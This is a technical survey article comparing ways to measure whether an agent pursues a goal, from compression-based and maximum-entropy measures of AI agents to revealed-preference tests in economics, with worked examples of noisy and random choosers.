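In the run with two balloons, a single fixed goal explained the behaviour less well than a device did, so Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. Allowing for changes adds at most $\ln(t+1)$ nats in total if the goal never changes, and each change adds roughly another $\ln(t+1) + \ln 4$. With one change allowed for, the agent explanation did much better than the device explanation.

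The left-or-right agent's misses take fewer bits to describe as errors than as brief changes of goal, in which it wanted to avoid the food. Treating them as errors takes 474 bits. Treating them as changes of goal takes about 1,600, because the thousand-step run would need about 180 changes at around nine bits each. So this method allows for an agent that occasionally changes its goal, but inventing a new goal for every random action makes the description longer.

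For the 100 random steps, the method gave a probability of 92% to the device and 8% to the agent. But neither explanation compressed the run, because encoding it by uniform guessing takes only 138.6 nats, fewer than either explanation needs. When guessing is added as a third hypothesis with an equal prior, it gets about 95%, the device about 5% and the agent less than half a percent. The noise model did reflect the randomness. Its best value of $\varepsilon$ was around 0.6, which lies between the rates at which uniform choice misses a best move, 75% when one of four moves is best and 50% when two are.

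### Paying for the utility function and for computing time

The four balloons had equal weights, but one can also give a utility function of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. The patched function from the thousand-step run needs 524 bits to list every exception. This method requires a noise model for every function, which adds 10 bits to specify a miss rate of zero, for a total of 534. The 50-bit goal, with its noise model and 100 misses, takes 524 bits. The simple goal is therefore about a thousand times as likely as the patched function, whereas the two tied when only the simple goal included a noise model.

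Weighting rules by length causes a different problem. If a device can be any computer program, some devices contain a procedure for maximising utility functions. Any agent then has an equivalent device that is longer only by the length of this procedure, so a goal's advantage over the best device is at most a constant. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises devices for slow computation. But if the prior doesn't also penalise agents for the computation they use in planning, everything may look like an agent. One correction they suggest is to give utility functions a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$, which doubles the penalty for each bit.

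### Goals and uniform choice

A simpler rival is an agent that chooses every action with equal probability. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use it to define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. They start with a utility function $U$ and consider every level of expected utility that some policy can reach. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume as little as possible about the agent beyond its level of success. In a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, this gives one Boltzmann policy $\pi_\beta$ for each value of $\beta$. (Over several steps, the value of an action includes what the agent can expect later, given that it will keep making errors.)

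MEG measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's actions than uniform guessing does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{m}\right)\right].$$

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can see cheese on its left or right and goes to it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best value of $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, which gives a probability of $2/(2+\tfrac12) = 80\%$. The average log of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a fair coin, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69. The left-or-right agent scores 0.37 nats per step, or 0.53 bits. Over 1,000 steps, that is 531 bits, close to the 525 bits that could be spent on describing a goal while still shortening the whole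 description. MEG is roughly this saving before subtracting the bits needed to describe the goal.

An agent that chooses uniformly scores zero for every utility function, because no prediction beats uniform guessing on average. Any agent also scores zero for an outcome it can't influence. Multiplying all utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate. But a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative when the agent does worse than random.

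This measure does not easily distinguish goals from the means to those goals. Suppose an agent can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent must then score at least as high for some utility function of tomorrow's state as for any utility function of next week's outcome. This helps an observer who can't wait a week, but a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show that the agent wants that state for its own sake.

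### Searching for a utility function

If nobody knows what the agent is after, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score in a class $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{U \in \mathcal{U}} \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi).$$

If the class contains all utility functions that depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent. The score therefore stays at 0.19. Widening the class never lowers the score. When the class includes every function of the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

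A stochastic policy's score depends on whether one measures the policy itself or a recorded run. The left-or-right agent's policy can't score above 0.37 nats per step, however wide the class is, because nothing predicts an action better on average than its true probability. But MacDermott and colleagues also allow an observer to estimate the score from recorded runs. If the class includes the indicator function for a recorded run, that function predicts every move in the run and scores 0.69 nats per step, even if the agent chose each move by tossing a coin.

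Even a narrower class of utility functions can badly inflate the score. Suppose an observer tries a million unrelated utility functions on 100 steps by an agent that chooses by tossing a coin. The best function will typically match about 74 of the steps, for a score of 0.12 nats per step, more than half the mouse's. Naming one function in a million takes 20 bits, but using this one shortens the description of the steps by only about 17 bits. Subtracting the 20 bits would therefore have revealed the coincidence, but MEG doesn't do this. MacDermott and colleagues instead suggest choosing variables that exclude the agent's actions, such as states of the environment. This works only if those states don't record the actions, as footprints in snow would.

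Their experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, avoiding a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it one square further up than intended with a probability of 0.3. The goal is worth 10 points, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The researchers took a policy that was optimal for these rewards and made it epsilon-greedy, with nine rates of random action. They measured MEG for the actual rewards and for the best function of the agent's position that they could find using a small neural network.

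| $\varepsilon$ | MEG for the actual rewards | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, but the first one starts surprisingly low. In another experiment with the same rewards, the optimal policy scored 37.8. With four moves, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 should leave around 70% of this score, not 6%, if the noise model allowed for errors at a constant rate. The likely reason for the gap is that the noise model assumes Boltzmann choice, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent errs as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A Boltzmann agent needs a low $\beta$ to be at all likely to make errors that lose so much reward, and it would then make many more minor errors than this agent does. The neural network probably found utilities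 under which a Boltzmann agent's errors look more like those of the actual agent. So the wrong noise model can make an agent appear to pursue its own goal weakly and another goal strongly.

The other experiment kept the policies optimal and enlarged the goal from one square to four. MEG for the actual rewards was 37.8 for one square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 for two, three and four. When a task is easier, more policies do well at it, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent pursued it. When the reward function was found by search, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares fitted well. For one goal square this score was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the actual rewards. The search can stop at a function that isn't the best one, so it gives only a lower bound.

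MEG also depends on which situations the agent meets. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. Calculating MEG also requires being able to run other policies in the same environment, not just having a record of the agent's behaviour.

### Goals that are easier to state than to achieve

It is easy to state the goal of winning at chess and hard to write a program that achieves it. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, bases her measure on this difference. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, she discusses the familiar problem that some indicator function fits any policy. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, give her measure as

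$$g(\pi) = \sup_{u,M}\left(\min_{\pi':\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[u]} K(\pi') - K(u,M)\right).$$

Here $M$ is a universal computer that determines the probabilities the agent assigns to different environments, and both expectations use those probabilities. For each pair of a utility function $u$ and a computer $M$, one takes the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as $\pi$ according to $u$, and subtracts the complexity of the pair. The score is the largest difference that any pair gives (strictly, the smallest number that no difference exceeds).

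An indicator function gains nothing here, because it is about as complex as the policy it describes. Xu and Rivera say that policies which are fundamentally complex or random score close to zero. If somebody fills in a long table of actions by tossing coins, the policy is complex, but so is any utility function that singles it out. If the agent instead tosses the coins as it acts, its policy is a short program with a random source, so there is no complexity for a goal to explain.

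The left-or-right agent also scores close to zero. "Go to the food" is a very short policy and does better than the agent, so the minimum is small. The agent has a goal in the ordinary sense, but pursuing it takes no skill. A chess program that plays one move in twenty at random might do much better on a version of the measure that accounts for computing time. It may still beat every short and fast program, and a high score requires only good results, not the best move every time. The measure has no noise model, so the score doesn't depend on whether the bad moves come from random choices at a constant rate or from Boltzmann choice.

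Without a limit on computing time, this measure has the same problem as telos. Exhaustive search takes little code, so even a good chess program wouldn't score well. A reader of Kosoy's article pointed this out and added that a short instruction to search for an enormous time can improve a program's results without making it much longer. Kosoy replied that she knew about the problem and regards the unlimited version as a toy model. A realistic version would use a measure of complexity that includes computing resources.

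### Drawing policies and rewards at random

Ngo himself mentored the project by Xu and Rivera, who wanted a measure that researchers could compute more easily. They compare two ways of drawing a deterministic policy $\pi_0$. One can draw it uniformly from all policies, or draw a reward for every state or transition and then take a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The measure is the ratio

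$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random rewards})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{uniform policies})}.$$

Suppose an animal lives in two fields and can stay or cross over at each step. Its reward depends only on which field it is in. It has four policies. The best policy is to stay in the field with the higher reward and cross over from the other. Two of the four policies are therefore each optimal half the time, which gives each a ratio of $\tfrac12 / \tfrac14 = 2$. Always staying and always crossing over are never optimal, so their ratio is zero.

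In the left-or-right world, the ratio for going to the food depends on what the rewards may refer to. If each combination of food position and move has its own random reward, all four fixed rules are equally likely to be optimal, and the ratio is 1. If rewards depend only on whether the agent eats, the ratio is 2. These figures are for the rule without its coin tosses, because the basic definition covers only deterministic policies. Xu and Rivera suggest also drawing near-optimal policies so that agents that make errors can count.

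In larger environments, nobody can list all the reward functions. Xu and Rivera therefore train a classifier, a program that estimates which of the two methods produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier assigns probability $p$ to random rewards, then $G = p/(1-p)$. In the two fields, a perfect classifier would give $p = 2/3$ for a sensible policy, so $G$ is again 2.

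To penalise complicated reward functions, they also draw *sparse* ones, which give rewards in only a few states or transitions and practically nothing elsewhere. They can then compare policies from sparse rewards with those from ordinary random rewards or with uniformly drawn policies. But sparse isn't quite the same as simple. "One point in every even-numbered state" is a short description of a function with rewards in half the states. Specifying the locations of three rewards placed arbitrarily among a million states takes about 60 bits.

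Their first experiment used 10,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions. Every state had an action that left the agent where it was. Half the policies were optimal for random rewards, and the other half were random. The optimal policies tended to stay put less often and to have more other states within direct reach, which fits earlier work on why optimal policies tend to seek power. These were the two most useful clues, in that order. The same clues weren't enough to tell sparse rewards from ordinary ones. When the transitions had less structure, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all policies, which makes them hard to tell from random ones.

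In the second experiment, Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on ordinary random rewards in Taxi, a simulated taxi service with 500 states and six actions. The classifiers separated these policies well. But when Xu and Rivera took policies trained to do the actual taxi job and changed their actions in 70 to 80 states, the ratings barely changed, even though the changes left the taxi stuck in loops. The ratings also barely changed when the researchers swapped every action for a neighbouring one, while ensuring that policies that stayed put still did so. The classifiers seem to have learned how often a policy stays put. Policies that rarely stay put are more likely to come from random rewards, but they don't necessarily pursue a goal. The classifiers would therefore be no use for deciding whether an agent with many random actions still has a goal.

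The last experiment fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and others from just one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could also tell such versions apart, with over 70% accuracy, when they had learned from a different set of problems. This shows that the type of training leaves a trace inside the model, but not that learning from fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they couldn't independently establish which systems were more goal-directed.

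### Allowing for what the agent can do

An agent may miss the food because it doesn't try or because it can't see well. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as it can, 0 means no better than random, and a negative score means worse than random. A score above 1 would show that the researchers had misjudged its capabilities. In one of their tasks, a language model has to measure blocks and build a tower. A model that measures badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

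If performance is the share of steps that end at the food, the left-or-right agent achieves 90%, an agent that chooses by coin toss 50%, and an agent that never misses 100%. The left-or-right agent therefore makes 40 of the 50 points of possible improvement over chance and scores 0.8, which is the share of its actions that aren't random. But if it can identify the correct side only 90% of the time, 90% is the best it can do, so it scores 1. Its record of moves is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a separate test of its eyesight.

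The measures disagree even about very simple agents:

| Measure | Goes to the food 90% of the time | Tosses a coin at every step | Avoids the food 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds for an agent against a device | 21 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 21 to 1 |
| MEG per step, in nats | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Policy complexity minus utility complexity | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Performance relative to capability | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

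The last row assumes that the agents could always reach the food. It is also the only row that separates seeking the food from avoiding it, because its task is fixed in advance. Only the second and fourth rows clearly separate the coin-tosser from the other two. A low complexity score means that the behaviour is easy to produce. An agent with a goal can behave that way too, so a low score shouldn't count against the agent in the first column.

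The measures also give different results for contrived utility functions. Under a prior that favours short functions, the patched function for the thousand-step run scores slightly worse than the simple goal, and it gains nothing under Kosoy's measure. But if an observer estimates MEG from that run using a class that includes the patched function, that function scores 0.69 nats per step against 0.37 for the simple goal. For an agent with many random actions, MEG therefore needs either a narrow class of functions chosen before the run or an added penalty for each function's length.

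*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and proposes using simulations to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges. The objection has less force against Orseau and colleagues, who present their result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's prior. The left-or-right agent gives some support to both sides, because changing the list of devices reduced its odds of being an agent from 21:1 to 2:1, but no reasonable list would make its moves look like coin tosses.

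Experiments can reveal more about an agent's goal than passive observation. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal from behaviour if they can see everything relevant and design new environments, and if the agent maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to those environments. The paper describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, and also looks for representations of goals inside the models. An agent that tosses coins does not maximise its utility perfectly, but an observer who knows its noise model can still learn a good deal by moving the food.

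## Testing choices against what random choice would produce

Economists watch what people buy as prices change and check whether any sensible utility function fits the purchases, much as an observer can test the left-or-right agent by moving the food. They don't need to know in advance what the buyer wants. But random purchases often fit some utility function too, so a good fit is little evidence that the buyer is maximising utility until one knows how often random purchases would fit.

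### The generalised axiom and Afriat's theorem

Suppose a buyer has 10 to spend each week on rice and beans, and spends all of it. In the first week a kilo of rice costs 2 and a kilo of beans costs 1, written (2,1). She buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans, written (4,2). In the second week the prices are (1,2), and she buys (2,4).

In the first week, (2,4) would have cost only 8. She could have bought it and spent the other 2 on more food, so if she always prefers more food to less, she must prefer (4,2) to (2,4). In the second week, (4,2) would have cost only 8, so by the same reasoning she must prefer (2,4) to (4,2). No utility function that rises with the amount of food fits both purchases.

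More generally, let $x^t$ be the bundle somebody buys at prices $p^t$, and let $p^t \cdot y$ be what another bundle $y$ would have cost at those prices. The bundle $x^t$ is *revealed preferred* to $y$, written $x^t R\, y$, if $p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot y$. It is *strictly* revealed preferred, written $x^t P\, y$, if $y$ would have been strictly cheaper. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, says that no chain of purchases satisfies

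$$x^1 R\, x^2 R \cdots R\, x^K \quad \text{and} \quad x^K P\, x^1.$$

The axiom assumes that more is better because otherwise, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out, a constant utility function would fit every possible set of purchases. (The assumption also needs goods that one can buy in any quantity. If the shop sells only whole sacks, a buyer may have no use for the money left over, and a cheaper bundle can then be just as good as the one she bought.)

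Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is more surprising. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function fits it. (Concave means, roughly, that extra food never becomes more valuable as one gets more of it.) The proof finds a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ for each purchase such that

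$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } t,$$

and then defines

$$U(x) = \min_t \big[\,u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t)\,\big].$$

The inequalities ensure that $U(x^t) = u^t$. Any other bundle the buyer could have afforded at purchase $t$ costs no more than $x^t$, so the term for that purchase is at most $u^t$, and so is the minimum. Hence she couldn't have chosen a bundle with higher utility.

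Suppose the buyer had taken (2,6) in the first week and (6,2) in the second. Each of these bundles would have cost 14 at the other week's prices, so neither is revealed preferred to the other, and GARP holds. With $u^t = 10$ and $\lambda^t = 1$ for both purchases, Afriat's function for $r$ kilos of rice and $b$ kilos of beans is

$$U(r,b) = \min(2r+b,\; r+2b).$$

This is what the bundle would cost at the first week's prices or the second week's, whichever is less.

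The function contains one term for each purchase, so it can become as long as the record of purchases, like the utility function patched with every exception. But a patched function exists for any record, while no increasing utility function fits the buyer who took (4,2) and then (2,4). One would fit her if utility could also depend on the week, so the test works only when utility has a narrow domain.

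Afriat's function does not make each purchase uniquely best either. At prices (2,1), it gives the same utility to every bundle that costs 10 and contains at most $3\frac13$ kilos of rice. The function $r^{0.37} + b^{0.37}$ (with the exponent rounded) does make both purchases uniquely best. But if the price of rice rises to 3 and beans still cost 1, Afriat's function predicts that the buyer will buy no rice, while this one predicts about 1.1 kilos. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many utility functions may fit the same finite set of purchases. So passing the test shows that some utility function fits them, but we may not learn much about which one from a few purchases.

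### Measuring near-fits

An exact test treats a buyer who wastes a penny like one who wastes half her money. *Afriat's efficiency index*, usually called the critical cost efficiency index or CCEI, measures how much waste one must allow before the violations disappear. One picks a number $e$ between 0 and 1 and counts $x^t$ as revealed preferred to $y$ only if

$$e\, p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot y.$$

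The index is the largest $e$ at which no cycle with a strict step remains. In the example, the buyer spent 10 on each bundle when the other would have cost 8, so her index is 0.8. To keep describing her as a utility maximiser, we have to allow her to waste a fifth of her budget.

A trader could make money from her. He buys (4,2) for 8 in the second week and (2,4) for 8 in the first, and sells her each bundle for what she paid for it. He receives 20 for goods that cost him 16. Federico Echenique and colleagues use this profit as another measure of inconsistency. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) reports that when they applied it to records of supermarket purchases, they found violations were common but didn't cost the shoppers much.

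*Revealed Rationality* points out a flaw in the efficiency index, which can be 1 even when a buyer's choices violate GARP. Suppose the buyer takes (4,2) in the first week and $3\frac13$ kilos of each good in the second. The second bundle costs exactly 10 in both weeks, so (4,2) is revealed preferred to it, though not strictly. The second bundle is strictly revealed preferred to (4,2), which would have cost 8 in the second week. These choices violate GARP, but any $e$ below 1 removes the violation, so the index is 1.

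The other common measure, due to Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks, is the largest number of purchases that satisfy the axiom together. In the two-week example, we can keep only one of the two purchases. We can apply the measure to the left-or-right agent by treating each step as a choice between eating and not eating. In the thousand-step run, we must drop the 100 misses to make the choices consistent. The Houtman-Maks measure is therefore 900, and finding it amounts to counting the exceptions.

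Choi, Kariv and colleagues, in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, describe drawbacks of both measures. One large violation can lower a buyer's efficiency index more than many small ones, and the index doesn't identify which purchases are responsible. The Houtman-Maks measure may discard a purchase whose violation would vanish with a tiny change to the budget, and calculating it can take a lot of computing. The efficiency index therefore depends on the size of the errors, much as Boltzmann choice does, while the Houtman-Maks measure depends on their number, much as epsilon-greedy choice does.

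### Random shoppers and the law of demand

How would somebody who chose at random do on the two-week test? Suppose a buyer spends 10 each week and picks a point on the budget line with equal chances everywhere along it. In the first week she can buy between 0 and 5 kilos of rice. Her bundle would have been affordable in the second week only if it contains at least $3\frac13$ kilos, which happens a third of the time. By symmetry, her second bundle would have been affordable in the first week a third of the time. She violates GARP only if both happen, and the chance of that is

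$$\tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac19.$$

A random buyer therefore passes eight times out of nine. If true utility maximisers always pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a buyer is maximising rather than choosing at random by only 9/8. The efficiency index is no more informative here, because the random buyer's average index is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

Gary Becker had used random shoppers for another purpose in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, published in 1962. He wanted to know whether people must be rational for the law of demand to hold, which says that they buy less of a good when its price rises. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, reconstructs the argument. Let $\alpha$ be the share of income $I$ that a shopper spends on beans. If she draws $\alpha$ at random, with the same distribution at all prices and incomes,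 and its average is $\bar\alpha$, then her average purchases are

$$\bar r = \frac{(1-\bar\alpha)\,I}{p_r}, \qquad \bar b = \frac{\bar\alpha\, I}{p_b}.$$

Each falls as the price of that good rises. They are also exactly what someone would buy if they maximised $r^{1-\bar\alpha}\, b^{\bar\alpha}$, a common kind of utility function called Cobb-Douglas.

In the two-week example, $\bar\alpha$ is a half. The random buyers' average bundle is (2.5, 5) in the first week and (5, 2.5) in the second. Each average bundle would have cost 12.5 at the other week's prices, so the averages satisfy GARP, and the utility function "rice times beans" fits them perfectly. But one in nine of the buyers violates GARP, and none of the buyers has this utility function.

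Peck simulated random shoppers with an income of 100 and lowered the price of one good from 2 to 1. On average, a quarter of random shoppers should buy less of the good after such a fall, and 4 of the 14 he lists did. Over three different prices, 8 of the 14 bought more at a higher price than at a lower one at least once. The average purchase still rose as the price fell, from 14.5 units at a price of 4 to 22.7 at 2 and 42.6 at 1. In a harder test, he changed everyone's income along with the price, so that they could just afford the bundle random shoppers buy on average at the first price. The average choice of ten shoppers still broke the rules of consistent choice, but the average of fifty didn't.

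Peck concludes that rationality is a convenient way to summarise and predict the behaviour of markets, because economists mostly care about averages. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same argument. It argues that if budgets alone produce the law of demand, the law is no evidence that anybody maximises anything, and one can't infer people's welfare from their purchases. The essay compares keeping the assumption of utility maximisation to assuming that people maximise utility "and that utility is purple".

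The utility function "rice times beans" predicts the average purchase very well and takes only a few bits to state. But it predicts that a single shopper will buy the same bundle every time, when her actual purchases are scattered all along the budget line. Anyone who has only the averages can't tell a crowd of random shoppers from a crowd that maximises this function.

### How often random choices pass

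Becker's random shopper later became a rival hypothesis. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* traces this change and surveys six experiments that used random choice this way. Bronars (1987) took the main step in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*. He defined the *power* of a revealed-preference test as the chance that random choices on the same budgets violate the axiom. The two-week test has a power of 1/9.

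Power depends on where the budget lines cross. If one line lies wholly above the other, as when a household gets richer while prices stay the same, no pair of purchases can violate GARP and the power is zero. According to Andreoni and colleagues, other economists had noted that tests on yearly household data may be quite weak because incomes grow and relative prices are fairly stable.

More purchases also make a random buyer more likely to violate GARP. Suppose the buyer faces each of the two lines five times. She violates GARP if at least one bundle from each line would have been affordable on the other. A random buyer does this 75% of the time, or 97% of the time if she faces each line ten times.

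However, buyers who do have a goal are also more likely to fail longer tests. Suppose a buyer takes (2,6) on the first line and (6,2) on the second, but each time has a 20% chance of picking a random point on the line instead. She violates GARP 25% of the time over ten purchases on each line, and 99.8% of the time over a hundred on each. This is Ngo's argument with an increasing utility function in place of a simple one.

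The efficiency index doesn't solve this problem. It depends on the worst cycles in the record, so it can fall but never rise as the record grows. On these two lines it tends towards 0.5 both for the buyer who is random 20% of the time and for the buyer who is always random. The Houtman-Maks count does separate them, since in a long run one has to drop about 3% of the first buyer's purchases and about 17% of the second's. The share of choices to drop therefore seems the better measure for an agent with many random actions, as long as one compares it with the share for random choice.

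A single score can combine the pass rate with the difficulty of the test. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, point out that when people pass, it is hard to know whether to celebrate the theory or to conclude that "almost anything goes". They use a measure of predictive success that the economist Reinhard Selten had proposed in 1991. If $r$ is the share of people who pass and $a$ is the share of all possible behaviour that would pass, the score is

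$$m = r - a.$$

A theory that rules nothing out has $r = a = 1$ and scores zero. A theory scores close to 1 if everybody satisfies it but almost no possible behaviour would. If random buyers choose uniformly along the budget lines, $a$ is one minus Bronars's power. On the two-week test, somebody who passes scores 1/9 and somebody who fails scores −8/9, so random buyers score zero on average. In a working paper, Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large panel of Spanish households and concluded that it can radically change one's view of how well economic theory performs.

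An ordinary revealed-preference test presumes that a buyer maximises utility until her purchases show otherwise. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, start instead from the hypothesis that she behaves randomly, and accept that she approximately maximises utility only if the data reject that hypothesis. Under this approach, passing the two-week test would be little evidence that she maximises utility, because eight out of nine random buyers pass too.

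The results depend on how "random" is defined. Andreoni and colleagues compare Bronars's three methods of generating random choices on two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and somebody else at various rates of exchange. In the other, they traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. The first method picks points uniformly on each budget line, the second draws random shares of spending that are equal on average, and the third centres the random shares on what people actually chose.

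| Share violating GARP | Dividing money | Choosing gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, first method | 75% | 91% |
| Random choice, second method | 59% | 80% |
| Random choice, third method | 44% | 86% |
| The people in the experiment | 9% | 44% |

With the first method, the Selten score is 0.66 for dividing money (91% minus 25%) and 0.47 for gambles (56% minus 9%). With the third method, the order reverses, with 0.35 for dividing money and 0.42 for gambles. It also reverses under the first method if everyone with an efficiency index of at least 0.95 counts as passing. Utility maximisation beats random choice in both experiments on every version, but which experiment supports it better depends on the random rule and the tolerance.

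A uniform benchmark can also mislead when people never choose near where the budget lines cross. Random buyers may then violate GARP often, but the people in the experiment would pass even if they had no stable preferences. One way to address this is to build artificial people by mixing real people's choices. Suppose Anna takes (4,2) and then (6,2), and Ben takes (2,6) and then (2,4). Each satisfies GARP. If we draw one of the two first-week bundles and one of the two second-week bundles at random, we get (4,2) and (2,4) a quarter of the time, and that pair violates GARP. Anna and Ben's passing is therefore some evidence that each has stable tastes. If both had instead bought mostly beans in the first week and mostly rice in the second, no mixture would violate GARP, so their passing would not be evidence of stable tastes.

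Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that mixing has its own weakness. If some people like rice and others like beans, mixing their choices produces artificial people who choose randomly in a way no actual person does. They therefore suggest drawing choices mainly from people who chose similarly on the other budgets.

### An experiment with a demanding test

A large experiment by Choi and colleagues (2014) shows how people do on a test that random choice hardly ever passes. They recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue and a red account by choosing a position on a budget line. The computer then picked one account with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it drew one round at random and paid the participant one euro for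 every four points from that round.

The lines differed from round to round, so many crossed. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose points uniformly at random on the lines, and every one violated GARP.

| | Participants | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | 22.8% | 0% |
| Efficiency index above 0.925 | more than 50% | about 5% |
| Average efficiency index | 0.881 | 0.659 |

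Another 22.4% of participants had some violations but an index above 0.95, a threshold suggested by the economist Hal Varian. The Selten score is about 0.23 with no tolerance and at least 0.40 with Varian's threshold. An average index of 0.881 on the 25 lines is much better evidence of utility maximisation than the 0.98 that a random buyer gets on the two-week test, because random choosers do much worse on the 25 lines.

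Most participants weren't perfect maximisers, and few behaved like random choosers. Choi and colleagues found that when the person mainly responsible for a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher on the index, the household had 15 to 19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation and household structure. The result changed little when they added proxies for differences in preferences and beliefs. This correlation doesn't establish that consistent choices make people rich, but it would be surprising if the index measured only luck.

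Even a perfect score doesn't show that somebody chose well. A participant who always put everything into the blue account would never violate GARP, because "maximise the blue points" fits all her choices. Yet on some lines she could have had 100 red points instead of 50 blue ones, with the same chance of being paid. Choi and colleagues note that people may also follow simple rules to cope with a complicated problem. Their choices can then be consistent without revealing their real preferences.

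Violation rates are harder to compare across experiments that lack a common benchmark. Andreoni and colleagues report that 57% of people violated GARP in an experiment with ten budgets and eight goods, and 30% did in one with five budgets and six kinds of orange juice. The difference may come from the people, the goods or the number of budgets. In another experiment, even very drunk people chose fairly consistently, which is interesting only if random choices would have failed the same test.

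### How many orderings a choice function needs

When no single utility function fits an agent's choices, one can try several. Suppose a diner orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No fixed ranking of the dishes explains both orders, but two rankings do if she uses one when frog's legs are on the menu and the other when they aren't. She might think that a kitchen that serves frog's legs can also be trusted to cook steak well.

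In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) ask how many rankings such explanations need in general. They consider $N$ options and a *choice function*, which picks one option from every possible menu. A set of rankings explains the function if every pick is the best option on its menu according to at least one ranking. They think an explanation is more informative when the function needs fewer rankings.

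$N$ rankings can explain any choice function over $N$ options, with each option first in one ranking. In fact, $N-1$ rankings are always enough. Let $b$ be an option that the function does not choose from the full menu. For every other option, use a ranking that puts that option first and $b$ second. When the function picks something other than $b$, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. When it picks $b$, some other option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking headed by the missing option explains the choice because $b$ comes next.

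Kalai and colleagues then prove that almost all choice functions need all $N-1$ rankings. If $N-2$ rankings or fewer were enough for a function, at least two options would be at the top of none of them. One of these, say $a$, would beat the other, $b$, in at most half of the rankings. When a menu contains $a$, $b$ and the top options of all the rankings in which $a$ beats $b$, those rankings favour their own top options over $a$, and the rest favour $b$. So the function could never pick $a$ from any such menu.

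There are at least $2^{(N-2)/2}$ such menus, and a function that picks at random would choose $a$ from each with a probability of at least $1/N$. It is very unlikely never to do so. Allowing for all the ways of choosing $a$, $b$ and the top options, the share of functions that need fewer than $N-1$ rankings is at most

$$N^2\, 2^N \left(1-\frac1N\right)^{2^{(N-2)/2}}.$$

For 20 options this is about 0.16%, and for 30 it is less than one in $10^{200}$. So if somebody fills in a table of choices at random, explaining the choices with several rankings will almost certainly take about as many rankings as there are options, and the explanation will rule out nothing.

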